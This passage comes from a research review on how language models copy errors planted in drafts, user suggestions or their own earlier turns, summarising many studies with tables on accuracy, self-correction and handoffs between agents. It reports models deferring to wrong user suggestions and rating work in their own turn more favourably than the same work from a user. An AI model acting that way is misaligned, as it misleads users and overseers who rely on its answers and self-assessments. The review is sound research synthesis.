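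Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the failed draft reads 6 × 4 + (3 − 2) = 25. The correct answer 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) = 24 keeps the draft's structure and is one change away from it, with a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign. Another correct answer, 6 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 24, is three changes away.

Across the models, answers written after reading a failed draft were closer to that draft than answers written without it, even when the researchers deleted the sentence that allowed models to reuse sound ideas. Accuracy also fell. For Qwen3-32B, it dropped from 78% without a draft to 43% with one and 25% with two. Models thus tend to adopt the structure of a failed attempt. But the study compares average distances, which can also fall when some answers repeat the draft exactly and the rest are independent of it. The full distribution of distances would show how much of the effect comes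 from answers that borrow only part of the draft.

#### A draft labelled as wrong

Perhaps the models fail to notice that the draft is wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a new prompt in which they described the draft as incorrect several times, in capital letters, and warned the model not to copy its final answer.

On AIME 2024, the label raised Nemotron-32B's score from 67.5% to 76.9%, still short of the 83.8% it reached with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 43.8% to 25.0%. On the MMLU questions, five of the six models tested scored higher with the labelled draft than with none, possibly because the label rules out one of the four options and so makes guessing easier. In the Game of 24, answers written with the labelled draft were still closer to it than answers written without a draft.

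The researchers also looked separately at the runs in which a model had itself declared the unlabelled draft incorrect. In these runs, Nemotron-32B reached 93% on AIME 2024, above its solo accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B reached only 29% despite having recognized the error. Because the selection favours runs that were going well, GPT-OSS-20B's result is more informative than Nemotron-32B's.

Several wrong drafts did more harm than one in most tests, and correct drafts usually brought large gains. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round of revising its own previous answer. A majority vote over its independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

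### Are stronger models more susceptible?

Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, claims in its catalogue entry *Adversarial Context Reasoning Brittleness* that stronger reasoning models are more susceptible to corrupted reasoning in their context. The entry credits this finding to *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a paper about training models to recover from corrupted steps. The four affected models listed in the entry have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't support claims about frontier models. But the paper also reports that models that express uncertainty, check their work and revise it tend to be substantially more robust.

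Better evidence for such a trend comes from Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They inserted text into the private reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 distillations with 7 to 70 billion parameters and let the models continue. When the text was the start of a solution to a different question, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to continue with the wrong question, and the same happened in two other model families. Full solutions to the right question that ended in a wrong answer sharply reduced accuracy at every size, but the researchers report no disadvantage for larger models in that case. Their trend is about distraction, which is a different failure from building on a wrong value.

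Most of the evidence suggests that errors in worked solutions harm stronger models less. In the test with one wrong equation, the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models lost more than 55 points and the largest ones lost at most 8. When given one failed draft on AIME 2024, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro kept at least 99% of the accuracy they had without it, Nemotron-32B kept 81%, GPT-OSS-120B 66% and GPT-OSS-20B 34%. Size alone predicts the loss less reliably. On the same problems, Nemotron-7B kept 79%, almost as much as the 32-billion-parameter version, and on a test of code reasoning the smaller Nemotron kept 81% and the larger one 70%.

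Some strong models also did badly. DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost 63% of its accuracy when the user supplied false equations, while a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 lost 7%. Most of the large model's loss disappeared when the prompt told it to correct errors, so it could often do the mathematics but had not treated checking the user's equations as part of the task.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did well, but every failed draft they were given came from an open model, mostly one weaker than they were at these problems. Nam and colleagues usually gave each commercial model its own most frequent mistake, and two of the three lost more than a third of their right answers. They tested different models, with a prompt that did not ask for any checking, so the source of the error may not explain the gap. Measuring how well GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro withstand the kind of error they are likely to make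 would require drafts written by those models themselves.

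## Does copying grow or shrink as tasks get harder?

Instruction-tuned models seem to copy errors more often as tasks get harder for them. Two studies from 2026 come close to measuring copy rates at several levels of difficulty, and both suggest this. Copied errors can still lower accuracy less on harder tasks, because a model that rarely solves a problem alone has few right answers to lose.

### What the accuracy drop mixes together

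Suppose a model receives flawed solutions and ignores a share *r* of them, solving those problems afresh. It copies the planted answer in all other cases. If its solo accuracy is *s*, then:

- accuracy with the flawed solution = *rs*
- accuracy drop = *s* − *rs* = *s*(1 − *r*)
- copy rate = 1 − *r*

With *r* = 0.6, the model copies 40% of the time. On easy problems with *s* = 0.95, its accuracy falls from 95% to 57%, a drop of 38 points. On hard problems with *s* = 0.40, it falls from 40% to 24%, a drop of 16 points. The model copies at the same rate in both cases, and its accuracy falls by the same 40% in relative terms, but the drops in points make it look as if it copies much less on hard problems.

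In practice *r* probably changes with difficulty too. The table shows two invented patterns, one in which the model re-solves fewer problems as they get harder and one in which it re-solves more.

| Solo accuracy | Copy rate, checking less on hard tasks | Drop in points | Copy rate, checking more on hard tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 70% | 66.5 |
| 70% | 40% | 28 | 40% | 28 |
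| 40% | 70% | 28 | 20% | 8 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 10% | 1 |

In the first pattern copying rises ninefold, yet the drop is about the same at both ends.

The relative drop also has a weakness. It measures copying only on the problems a model can solve, and *r* can vary from problem to problem with the model's confidence. Suppose again that *s* = 0.40 and the overall *r* is 0.6. If the model re-solves 80% of the problems it can solve and 47% of the others, its accuracy falls to 32%, a relative drop of 20%. If it re-solves 30% of the solvable problems and 80% of the others, its accuracy falls to 12%, a relative drop of 70%. The copy rate over all problems is 40% in both cases.

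In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested 16 model configurations on counterintuitive probability problems, which the models solved 59% of the time alone. Their accuracy fell by a relative 11% when the user gave a wrong number, and by 7% when the wrong number came with an argument written by the researchers. It fell by 34%, or roughly 20 points, when the argument was a wrong answer that another model had actually given. On the standard textbook problems, which the models solved 96% of the time alone, the same relative drop would have been about 33 points.

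When accuracy drops less on harder problems, lower starting accuracy may not be the whole reason. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems each model had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those it had rated hardest. Accuracy without the passage was 67% in the easiest group and 38% in the hardest, so the relative drops were 26% and 16%. The lower starting point therefore explains only part of the difference. The passage contained no planted answer, so this is evidence about distraction, not copying.

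### Rates at different levels of difficulty

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 instruct models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's suggestion. They graded each question's difficulty by how many of three reference models could answer it. The middle column below gives the share of right answers that became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that became right after a right suggestion.

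| Reference models that answered correctly | Right answers lost to a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers repaired by a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| All three (easiest) | 12.2% | 60.8% |
| Two | 24.7% | 61.5% |
| One | 35.0% | 59.1% |
| None (hardest) | 43.8% | 45.7% |

On the easiest questions, the models followed right suggestions about five times as often as wrong ones. On the hardest, the two rates were almost equal, so the models barely distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. The comparison is loose because the two rates come from different sets of questions, one that the model got right alone and one that it got wrong.

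Some of the lost answers were probably unstable to begin with. A right answer to a question that all three reference models got wrong may be a lucky guess, and any change to the prompt could change it. Even when the user's suggestion was right, the models switched away from 4.5% of their right answers on average, and this rate also rose with difficulty. The suggestions were answers to factual questions, with no steps that a model could check.

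In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) had a model solve problems step by step and kept only the solutions with correct answers. They then altered one step in each solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They counted the error as followed if the new answer was wrong. The share of errors followed is close to a copy rate over problems the model can solve, although the model may reach a different wrong answer from the one the altered step implies. The table gives this share, with solo accuracy in brackets, for school word problems (GSM8K), the knowledge questions in MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of logic, language and counting tasks.

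| Model | Word problems | Knowledge questions | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Both instruct models follow a larger share of errors as their solo accuracy falls. But solo accuracy does not fully explain the pattern, because Llama solved 55% of the word problems on its own and followed 12% of the errors in them, while Gemma solved 58% of BIG-Bench Hard on its own and followed 41%.

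Jia and Mu also used different kinds of errors. In the word problems, they changed a number or swapped an operation sign. In the other two sets, they inserted sentences, such as one that confidently asserted a wrong option. Nearly four-fifths of Gemma's altered word problems had a swapped sign, and Gemma followed only 2.6% of those errors, compared with 8.6% of the changed numbers. If a swapped sign leaves the correct result in place, the model has no wrong value to copy. The low rate on word problems may therefore be due as much to the kind of error as to the problems themselves.

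To separate the two influences, Jia and Mu inserted verbal errors into the word problems and numerical errors into BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic task, a set of long bracketed calculations. Gemma followed 6.5% of the verbal errors in the word problems. In the bracketed calculations, it followed 18.6% of the verbal errors and 64.5% of the numerical ones. Both kinds of error spread more in the harder task. The size of the numerical error made little difference. Raising a number by 1 produced a wrong answer in 6.1% of word problems and 68.1% of bracketed calculations, and doubling it did so in 5.9% and 66.4%.

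Using a statistical model of all the runs, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. This split is unreliable because their difficulty scale ranks the datasets, and therefore also reflects every other difference between them. Its top level contained only numerical errors in bracketed calculations, so the 46-point gap between numerical and verbal errors there could not count as an effect of the kind of error.

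The comparison between MMLU subjects is cleaner, because all of them use the same four-option format and the same kinds of error. These are some of the results for Gemma:

| Subject | Solo accuracy | Errors followed |
|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 93% | 7.5% |
| High-school biology | 88% | 13.9% |
| Anatomy | 70% | 25.0% |
| High-school physics | 67% | 35.2% |
| Formal logic | 48% | 40.7% |
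| College mathematics | 36% | 52.2% |

The college mathematics figure comes from only 90 runs, but the trend across 29 subjects is clear. As in Seo and colleagues' results, part of the trend may come from fragile answers, which fail after any change to the steps. A harmless edit to the same steps would show how many answers are fragile.

Jia and Mu also had two people label 500 of Gemma's runs without seeing the automatic labels. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program had often misread right answers as wrong. In a random sample, the program counted 11 of 25 runs on these tasks as failures, and the people counted 6. The people found 4 failures in 27 runs on MMLU and none in 8 on the word problems. By their labels, the three datasets stay in the same order, but the gaps between them are smaller than in the main table.

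The reasoning model followed few errors on any task, and its rates did not rise or fall consistently with its solo accuracy. Jia and Mu inserted the error into the steps that the model wrote after finishing its long chain of reasoning, so it may already have reached the right answer. For all three models, the error appeared in the model's own turn, where Tsui found that instruct models correct errors least often. The models might follow fewer errors if the same steps came from another agent.

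### Changed answers in debate and self-review

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, studied errors that models had made themselves. They used two protocols. In *debate*, three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, for five rounds in total. In *self-correction*, a single model answers and is then told to review and revise its work. Nilayam and colleagues compared each answer with the same agent's previous one and sorted the pairs into four regimes.

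| Previous answer | New answer is the same | New answer is different |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Boundary | Counted under detect-miscorrect if the new answer is wrong |
| Wrong | Inherit-propagate | Detect-correct if the new answer is right, detect-miscorrect if it is wrong |

The models were GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off, and Llama 3.2 1B. The problems came from GSM8K, the two hardest levels of MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Not every model was run on every test, and the main analysis covers 14 combinations of model, test and protocol. In each of the 14, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

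The table gives debate results for the two models evaluated on more than one test. The paper does not report the values in the last column, which are rough calculations from its figures.

| Model and test | Right in round one | Answers changed per round | Changed answers that were wrong | Wrong answers kept (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, hard MATH | 75.9% | 9.15% | 78.7% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA-Diamond | 66.4% | 8.39% | 66.9% | 75% |
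| GPT-4.1, AIME | 36.7% | 20.97% | 84.2% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard MATH | 79.4% | 1.26% | 64.3% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA-Diamond | 68.6% | 1.72% | 53.5% | 95% |

Estimates for GPT-4.1 suggest that inheritance of errors neither rises nor falls steadily with difficulty. The model changed its answers more than twice as often on AIME as on hard MATH or GPQA-Diamond, but this doesn't show greater vigilance, because it also had more wrong answers to change. About 63% of its answers were wrong at first on AIME, compared with 24% on hard MATH and 34% on GPQA-Diamond. The change rates cover both right and wrong answers, so dividing each rate by the share of wrong answers gives an estimate of how many errors the model changed. This suggests that it changed about 38% of its wrong answers on hard MATH, 25% on GPQA-Diamond and 33% on AIME, and inherited the rest.

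The calculation assumes that models changed only wrong answers. Nilayam and colleagues state that fewer than 2% of changes affected right ones, but their results make this hard to believe. In the self-correction runs on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 changed 21.65% of its answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Those corrections alone would have raised accuracy by 7 points, yet accuracy fell by 2, so the model must also have changed many right answers to wrong ones. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read stayed below 6% and would explain only part of the gap. In debate, about a quarter of GPT-4.1's changes on hard MATH and a third on GPQA-Diamond appear to have replaced right answers. If so, it kept roughly 71% and 83% of its wrong answers on those tests, rather than 62% and 75%.

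Even the corrected figures are not copy rates. The study counts every changed answer as a "detection", even if it changed by chance or only in format, such as from 12π to 37.7. An unchanged wrong answer is also ambiguous, since the model may have solved the problem again and repeated its mistake. Such repeats are especially likely here because the researchers set the models to vary their output as little as possible. They also become more likely as problems get harder, so the inherited share probably overstates copying most on AIME.

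### Errors a model could have caught

When solo accuracy is close to 100%, the accuracy that remains after a planted error is a fairly direct estimate of *r*. That remaining accuracy can still be low. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model on questions they had answered correctly on their own. After reading a passage that supported a wrong answer, the models were right only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time, although the prompt let them use their own knowledge. Models may be more likely to report what a passage says than to repeat the result of a flawed calculation.

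Tsui's three test sets run from trivial questions to difficult mathematics. When the error was in the user's message, the instruct models reached the right answer in 91% of cases on the easiest set, 88% on the middle set and 62% on the hardest. When the error was in the model's own turn, they did so in 50%, 18% and 20% of cases. The models must often have failed to check for errors on the easiest set, since those questions needed no reasoning. The results on the hardest set are harder to interpret, because the models presumably also get fewer of those questions right when working alone.

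Wording can have a similar effect. On Seo and colleagues' easiest questions, most phrasings of a wrong suggestion made little difference. But when the user wrote "We think the answer is X" and asked what "we" think, average accuracy on these questions fell to 57%. Seo and colleagues note that a model may treat this as a scene to continue rather than a claim to assess.

A model that can solve a problem may still fail to find the mistake in someone else's solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested this by asking models for the number of the first wrong step in a student's work, such as a step that says 48/2 = 16. Whether a model had solved a problem correctly did not strongly predict whether it found the error. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved more problems than most of the other models but was the worst at locating errors.

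But easy tasks don't always produce copying. In Jia and Mu's word problems, Gemma reached the right answer in 96% of runs, nearly always without mentioning the altered step. Llama 3.1 8B followed 12% of the errors in the same problems. However, it lost more than a third of its accuracy in Aravindan and Kejriwal's test, where the planted error was always a wrong result that it could use directly.

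### Errors a model cannot repair

On hard problems, a model may notice that something is wrong but be unable to correct it. GPT-OSS-20B often had this problem after rejecting a failed draft. When Seo and colleagues offered a new wrong answer to a model that had already answered incorrectly, the model found the right answer on 21.1% of the easiest questions and 4.6% of the hardest.

In Nilayam and colleagues' study, a third of the answers GPT-4.1 changed during debate on GPQA-Diamond were right after the change. A model that started with wrong answers and picked at random from the other three options would also be right a third of the time. If a third of the changes started from right answers, however, GPT-4.1 corrected about half of the wrong answers it changed, which is better than chance.

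Accuracy falls only if a model changes more right answers to wrong ones than it corrects. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that more agents or more rounds cannot improve accuracy as long as most changes end in a wrong answer, but this doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy. On AIME, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes in debate led to a wrong answer, but its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B corrected 0.75% of its answers per round and changed 11.08% to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 42% to 33%.

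*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that models checking solutions also rejected more of the correct ones as problems got harder. Their ability to spot wrong solutions showed no consistent trend. They rejected correct solutions partly because they often worked out their own answers for comparison, and on hard problems those answers were often wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrong rejections involved such a mistake.

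## Why does an instruct model accept a solution it could have corrected?

Instruct models probably accept errors they could correct because neither their training nor the prompt gets them to check. They reject short false statements more often than base models, which have only been pretrained, and they correct an error in a user's message more often than the same error in their own turn. Both results count against the simpler explanation that instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an instruct model, teaches them to treat supplied work as authoritative.

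### Four possible causes

Suppose a model reads that 17 × 24 = 398 and reports a profit of 994 dollars, although it could have worked out 408. At least four things might explain this:

- The model defers to the user, because training on human preferences rewarded agreement.
- It continues a coherent text, as it learned to do in pretraining. After a line about 398 pens, the next line usually multiplies 398.
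- It has seen few solutions that stop and correct themselves, so it rarely writes one.
- It does what the prompt asks. The user wants to know the profit and has not asked for a check of the first line.

If deference were the main cause, models should copy errors most when the user makes them, and instruct models should do so more than base models. If models mainly continue coherent text, base models should also copy errors, and a long, consistent passage should mislead models more than a bare claim. If the training data lack corrections, a few examples of self-correction should help, even if they teach no arithmetic. If the wording of the task is the cause, asking the model to check the solution should be enough to get it to correct the error.

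### Base models and instruct models

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of three small models. They gave each model a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then had it complete a sentence about the same fact. The false statement was either one short sentence or a passage with invented evidence. The table shows how often the models' completions agreed with it.

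| Model | Short claim: base | Short claim: instruct | Passage: base | Passage: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the models much more resistant to the short claim, which is the opposite of what we would expect from deference, but hardly more resistant to the passage. A worked solution is more like the passage, since each line supports the next, so these results favour the idea that models continue coherent text. However, the passage repeated the false answer three to five times, which may account for part of its effect. The prompts also had no user or assistant labels, so they do not directly test deference to a user. Finally, the models could recall the true fact from pretraining, whereas they would have to calculate the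 answer to the pens problem.

The effect of instruction tuning can also change during training. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on texts that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. At the start of instruction tuning, Llama2-7B gave the text's answer about 30% of the time. The rate rose to 60% early in tuning and then fell to around 35%, while scores on standard tests kept improving. The same rise and fall occurred with all three models and three training datasets.

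Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall in reliance on context to training examples whose context is redundant. If a passage says that Emmy played the violin, a model needs the passage to answer a question about her instrument. If the passage is about Einstein, the model may already know the answer. Early in training, examples like Emmy's produce larger errors and push the model to use the context. Once it handles those well, it improves further on examples like Einstein's by using its memory. The fall persisted when the researchers removed facts that overlapped with the test, and when they trained only on examples that included a context.

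Instruction tuning can make a model rely more or less on the text it reads, depending on the training data. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports that models trained on examples with context depend more on the supplied text and less on memory. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3 models with more context raised accuracy when the context at test time was right, but generally lowered it when the context contradicted the correct answer.

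Instruct models may depend more on worked examples than base models do. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) counted a school word problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Without examples, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 91% of the problems and the instruct version about 58%. With eight worked examples, they solved 95% and 92%. But the researchers generated the two versions' attempts by different methods, which may explain part of the first gap. The examples were also solutions to other problems and had no planted errors, so the result is only weak evidence about whether models copy errors.

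### The same error in two places

Tsui designed Self-Correction Bench to separate errors that a model cannot correct from errors that it merely fails to correct. Each item places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the error in the first position evidently has the knowledge to do so. The difference between the two positions gives the *self-correction blind spot*:

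blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the error's position makes no difference to how often the model recovers, while a blind spot of 1, or 100%, means the model recovers only when the error is in the user's message. If the model never recovers even then, the formula is undefined, and Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

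The first of the three test sets has trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. For the second, GPT-4.1 planted one mistake in each of a set of solutions to school word problems. The third uses real mistakes that language models made while solving harder mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy for 14 open instruct models. The last column shows the result of Tsui adding "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn.

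| Test set | Items | Error in user's message | Error in own turn | Own turn plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (SCLI5) | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School word problems (GSM8K-SC) | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics (PRM800K-SC) | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

For the word problems, the averages imply a blind spot of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. The average blind spot over all models and test sets was 64.5%. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the mistake was in the user's turn and 42.7% when it was in its own. Four open models averaged 62.8% on puzzles about logical order and shuffled objects.

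The blind spot is a ratio, so it can look large even for a model that rarely recovers from an error, wherever the error appears. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89% on the harder mathematics, where its accuracy was 18.1% when the error was in the user's message and 2.0% when it was in the model's own turn.

The results don't fit well with deference as the main cause, since the models readily corrected users. But a user's message and the model's own turn differ in more than authorship. A model is expected to reply to a wrong claim in a user's message, whereas if "The answer is 3" is already in its own turn, it can stop writing, as one did in Tsui's example. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the role label from that of the position in the conversation. Part of the cause may therefore be whether the model's task appears to be replying to a claim or finishing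 an answer.

The tested models would also not have made most of these errors themselves. Tsui took mistakes that three instruct models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's work. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of their mistakes that the models could have caught. They may have been unable to catch the rest. If so, moving a model's own mistake into a user's message would lead to few corrections, and a second copy of the same model would be poor at checking the first.

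### Training data without corrections

To explain the blind spot, Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but", "however" and "hmm" in training data. In five widely used instruction datasets, the median example contains none of these words, and at least 95% of examples contain no more than one. In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. This contrast partly reflects length, because reasoning texts are usually much longer. "But" and "however" also have many uses besides correction. The counts are therefore better for showing that ordinary instruction data contain few corrections than for estimating how much more common corrections are in reasoning text.

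A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning texts and tested it again.

| Test set | User's message: before | User's message: after | Own turn: before | Own turn: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| School word problems | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% |

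The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average, mostly because the model corrected far more of the errors in its own turn. But on two test sets, its accuracy on errors in the user's turn also fell by 10 to 12 points, which narrows the gap without improving self-correction. Measured against the original accuracy on the user's errors, the blind spot after training would be 22% on the trivial questions and 44% on the word problems, compared with the reported 9% and 35%.

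Over 98% of the training texts were unrelated to mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. Results from larger training runs also suggest this. Two Llama models that DeepSeek trained on 600,000 reasoning texts had blind spots that were, on average, 84.1% smaller than those of the instruct models Tsui compared them with.

Tsui concludes that the composition of the training data causes the blind spot. The experiment shows that examples of correction can reduce the blind spot, but not that instruction tuning created it, because a base model might be just as unlikely to correct the text it is continuing. Testing base models on the same items, without role labels, would help determine whether instruction tuning is responsible.

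### "Wait" and the steering experiment

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy in non-thinking mode to 87%, slightly above its accuracy in thinking mode. "But" and "However" helped less, raising average accuracy on the word problems to 61% and 60%, compared with 80% for "Wait". The models could evidently correct most of the planted errors once something in their own text interrupted the solution. Because every item contained an error, the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct solution.

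"Wait" has to come at the right point to help a model correct an error. Chen and colleagues put "Wait," in front of a wrong claim in a user's message, and in 8 of 12 settings the models flagged the error less often than without the word. Perhaps "Wait, 5 × 16 = 96" looks as if the user is correcting some other answer to 96.

Tsui also changed how a model represents the error without changing the text. A model turns text into lists of numbers, called *activations*, which its layers update one after another. Tsui recorded the activations at the last word or word fragment of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two is the *conversational-role direction*. Subtracting a multiple of this direction from one layer's activations moves them towards what they would be if the user had made the error. Changing activations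 in this way is called *steering*. The table shows accuracy on the school word problems.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in own turn, no steering | 1.9% | 19.0% |
| Steered, strength 3 | 25.8% | 31.4% |
| Steered, strength 5 | 31.4% | 60.8% |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 2.8% | 19.2% |
| Opposite direction, strength 5 | 0.1% | 27.6% |
| Error in user's message | 65.2% | 89.5% |

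Steering made both models correct more errors, and random changes of the same size did not. The model's representation of the role therefore affects whether it corrects itself. At strength 5, steering Qwen in the opposite direction also helped, so Qwen's rise to 60.8% may partly reflect a general disturbance. The direction that Tsui calculated from word problems also worked on the other test sets, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where there was little gap to close. But on word problems, steering did not bring either model back to the accuracy it reached when the error was in the user's message. "Wait" hardly moved either model along this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

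Role labels also change which parts of the text a model draws on. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long text and asked models to retrieve it. Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered 92.1% of the key words with role labels in the prompt and 95.8% without them. With the labels, the models studied gave less weight to the user's text and more to the assistant's. This could help explain why errors in a model's own turn are so persistent, but the researchers tested retrieval, not error correction. They also caution that the shift in weight may not fully explain the bias between roles.

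### When a reasoning model rejects a correct solution

In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better with the error in their own turn. Their readiness to reconsider can also lead them away from correct work. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted correct solutions into the reasoning of three models working on AIME 2024 problems. The solutions included the final answer and read as if the model had written them. The models often kept reasoning at length, doubted the solution and sometimes ended with a wrong answer. On one problem, no model confidently reached the right answer even with the solution inserted.

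The paper illustrates this behaviour with individual problems and average text lengths, but does not give an overall rejection rate. The researchers introduced most of the solutions with "Alternatively,", which may have prompted the models to look for another approach. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, correct drafts in the prompt usually brought large gains, so reasoning models do not generally reject supplied solutions.

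### Which role should a handoff use?

A program can pass on an agent's output under any role label. Tsui suggests that passing it on as outside material may partly overcome the blind spot, but did not test this in a pipeline.

Chen and colleagues come closer. In their first condition, the planted error appeared only in the model's earlier thought. In the other conditions, they added a second copy in a different role. The table shows how often models flagged the error in some of these tests, with 30 cases per condition.

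| Model and task | Own thought only | Copy in user message | Copy in tool result | Copy in memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

Llama flagged no errors in its own thought even though the prompt asked for a review, so the wording of the task is not the whole explanation. A request for corrections did, however, greatly help DeepSeek-R1-0528 with users' false equations. The outside role also mattered for Llama, which flagged 60% of the arithmetic errors in a user message but only 3% in a tool result. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 performed similarly across the three outside roles.

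Part of the gain may come from repeating the claim, because the first condition contained only one copy. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a second copy in brackets or neutral tags, without a new role. Setting the claim apart this way produced part of the improvement, and the role label added more. The table's flag rates also don't count silent recomputation. A single instruction to trust the claim without verifying it was enough to remove the models' resistance to outside errors. A handoff prompt that tells the receiver to rely on the previous agent's values could have the same effect.

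Role also affects how models judge finished work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. The models tended to rate the same action more favourably in their own turn than in a user's message. In the code-correctness test, models rated a working program above a faulty one 99% of the time when the code was in a user's message, but 92% of the time when it was in their own previous turn. Merely stating who had written the code made little difference. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

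This bias was much weaker, or absent, when the work came from another model or a person, so pipelines that put one agent's output in another's assistant turn might largely avoid it. However, the planted errors in Tsui's tests also came from outside the model, and the models still missed most of them in two of the three test sets. The results may differ because the study that found the bias asked for a rating, while Tsui's waited for an unprompted correction.

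None of these studies gives one agent's worked calculation to another under each role label and counts how often the answer is copied. Yang and colleagues come closest, with nearly equal rates for false summaries in three positions, but the summaries were not calculations, and none of the positions was the receiver's own turn. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) compares tool errors left in the tool message with errors that a program restates in a user turn. Those are failures that the tool reports, such as a missing file, whereas nothing marks 398 as wrong.

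Whether the receiver starts a new turn may also matter. Nam and colleagues' small models lost more accuracy from a user's wrong suggestion than from one wrong answer in an earlier assistant turn, the reverse of Tsui's pattern. Their models answered in a new turn, while Tsui's had to continue the turn that contained the error. A pipeline that makes the receiver finish a half-written answer may therefore copy more errors than one that presents the same text as a completed turn and asks for the next step.

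## What happens inside the model when it copies a value?

A language model can copy a number from its input or calculate one itself, and when the results differ, the two processes compete to determine what the model writes next. In instruct models with up to about 3 billion parameters, copying usually wins if the text already states an answer, even on problems the model could have solved correctly. Larger models copy less readily, though researchers have examined the internals of only a few.

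### How copying competes with calculation

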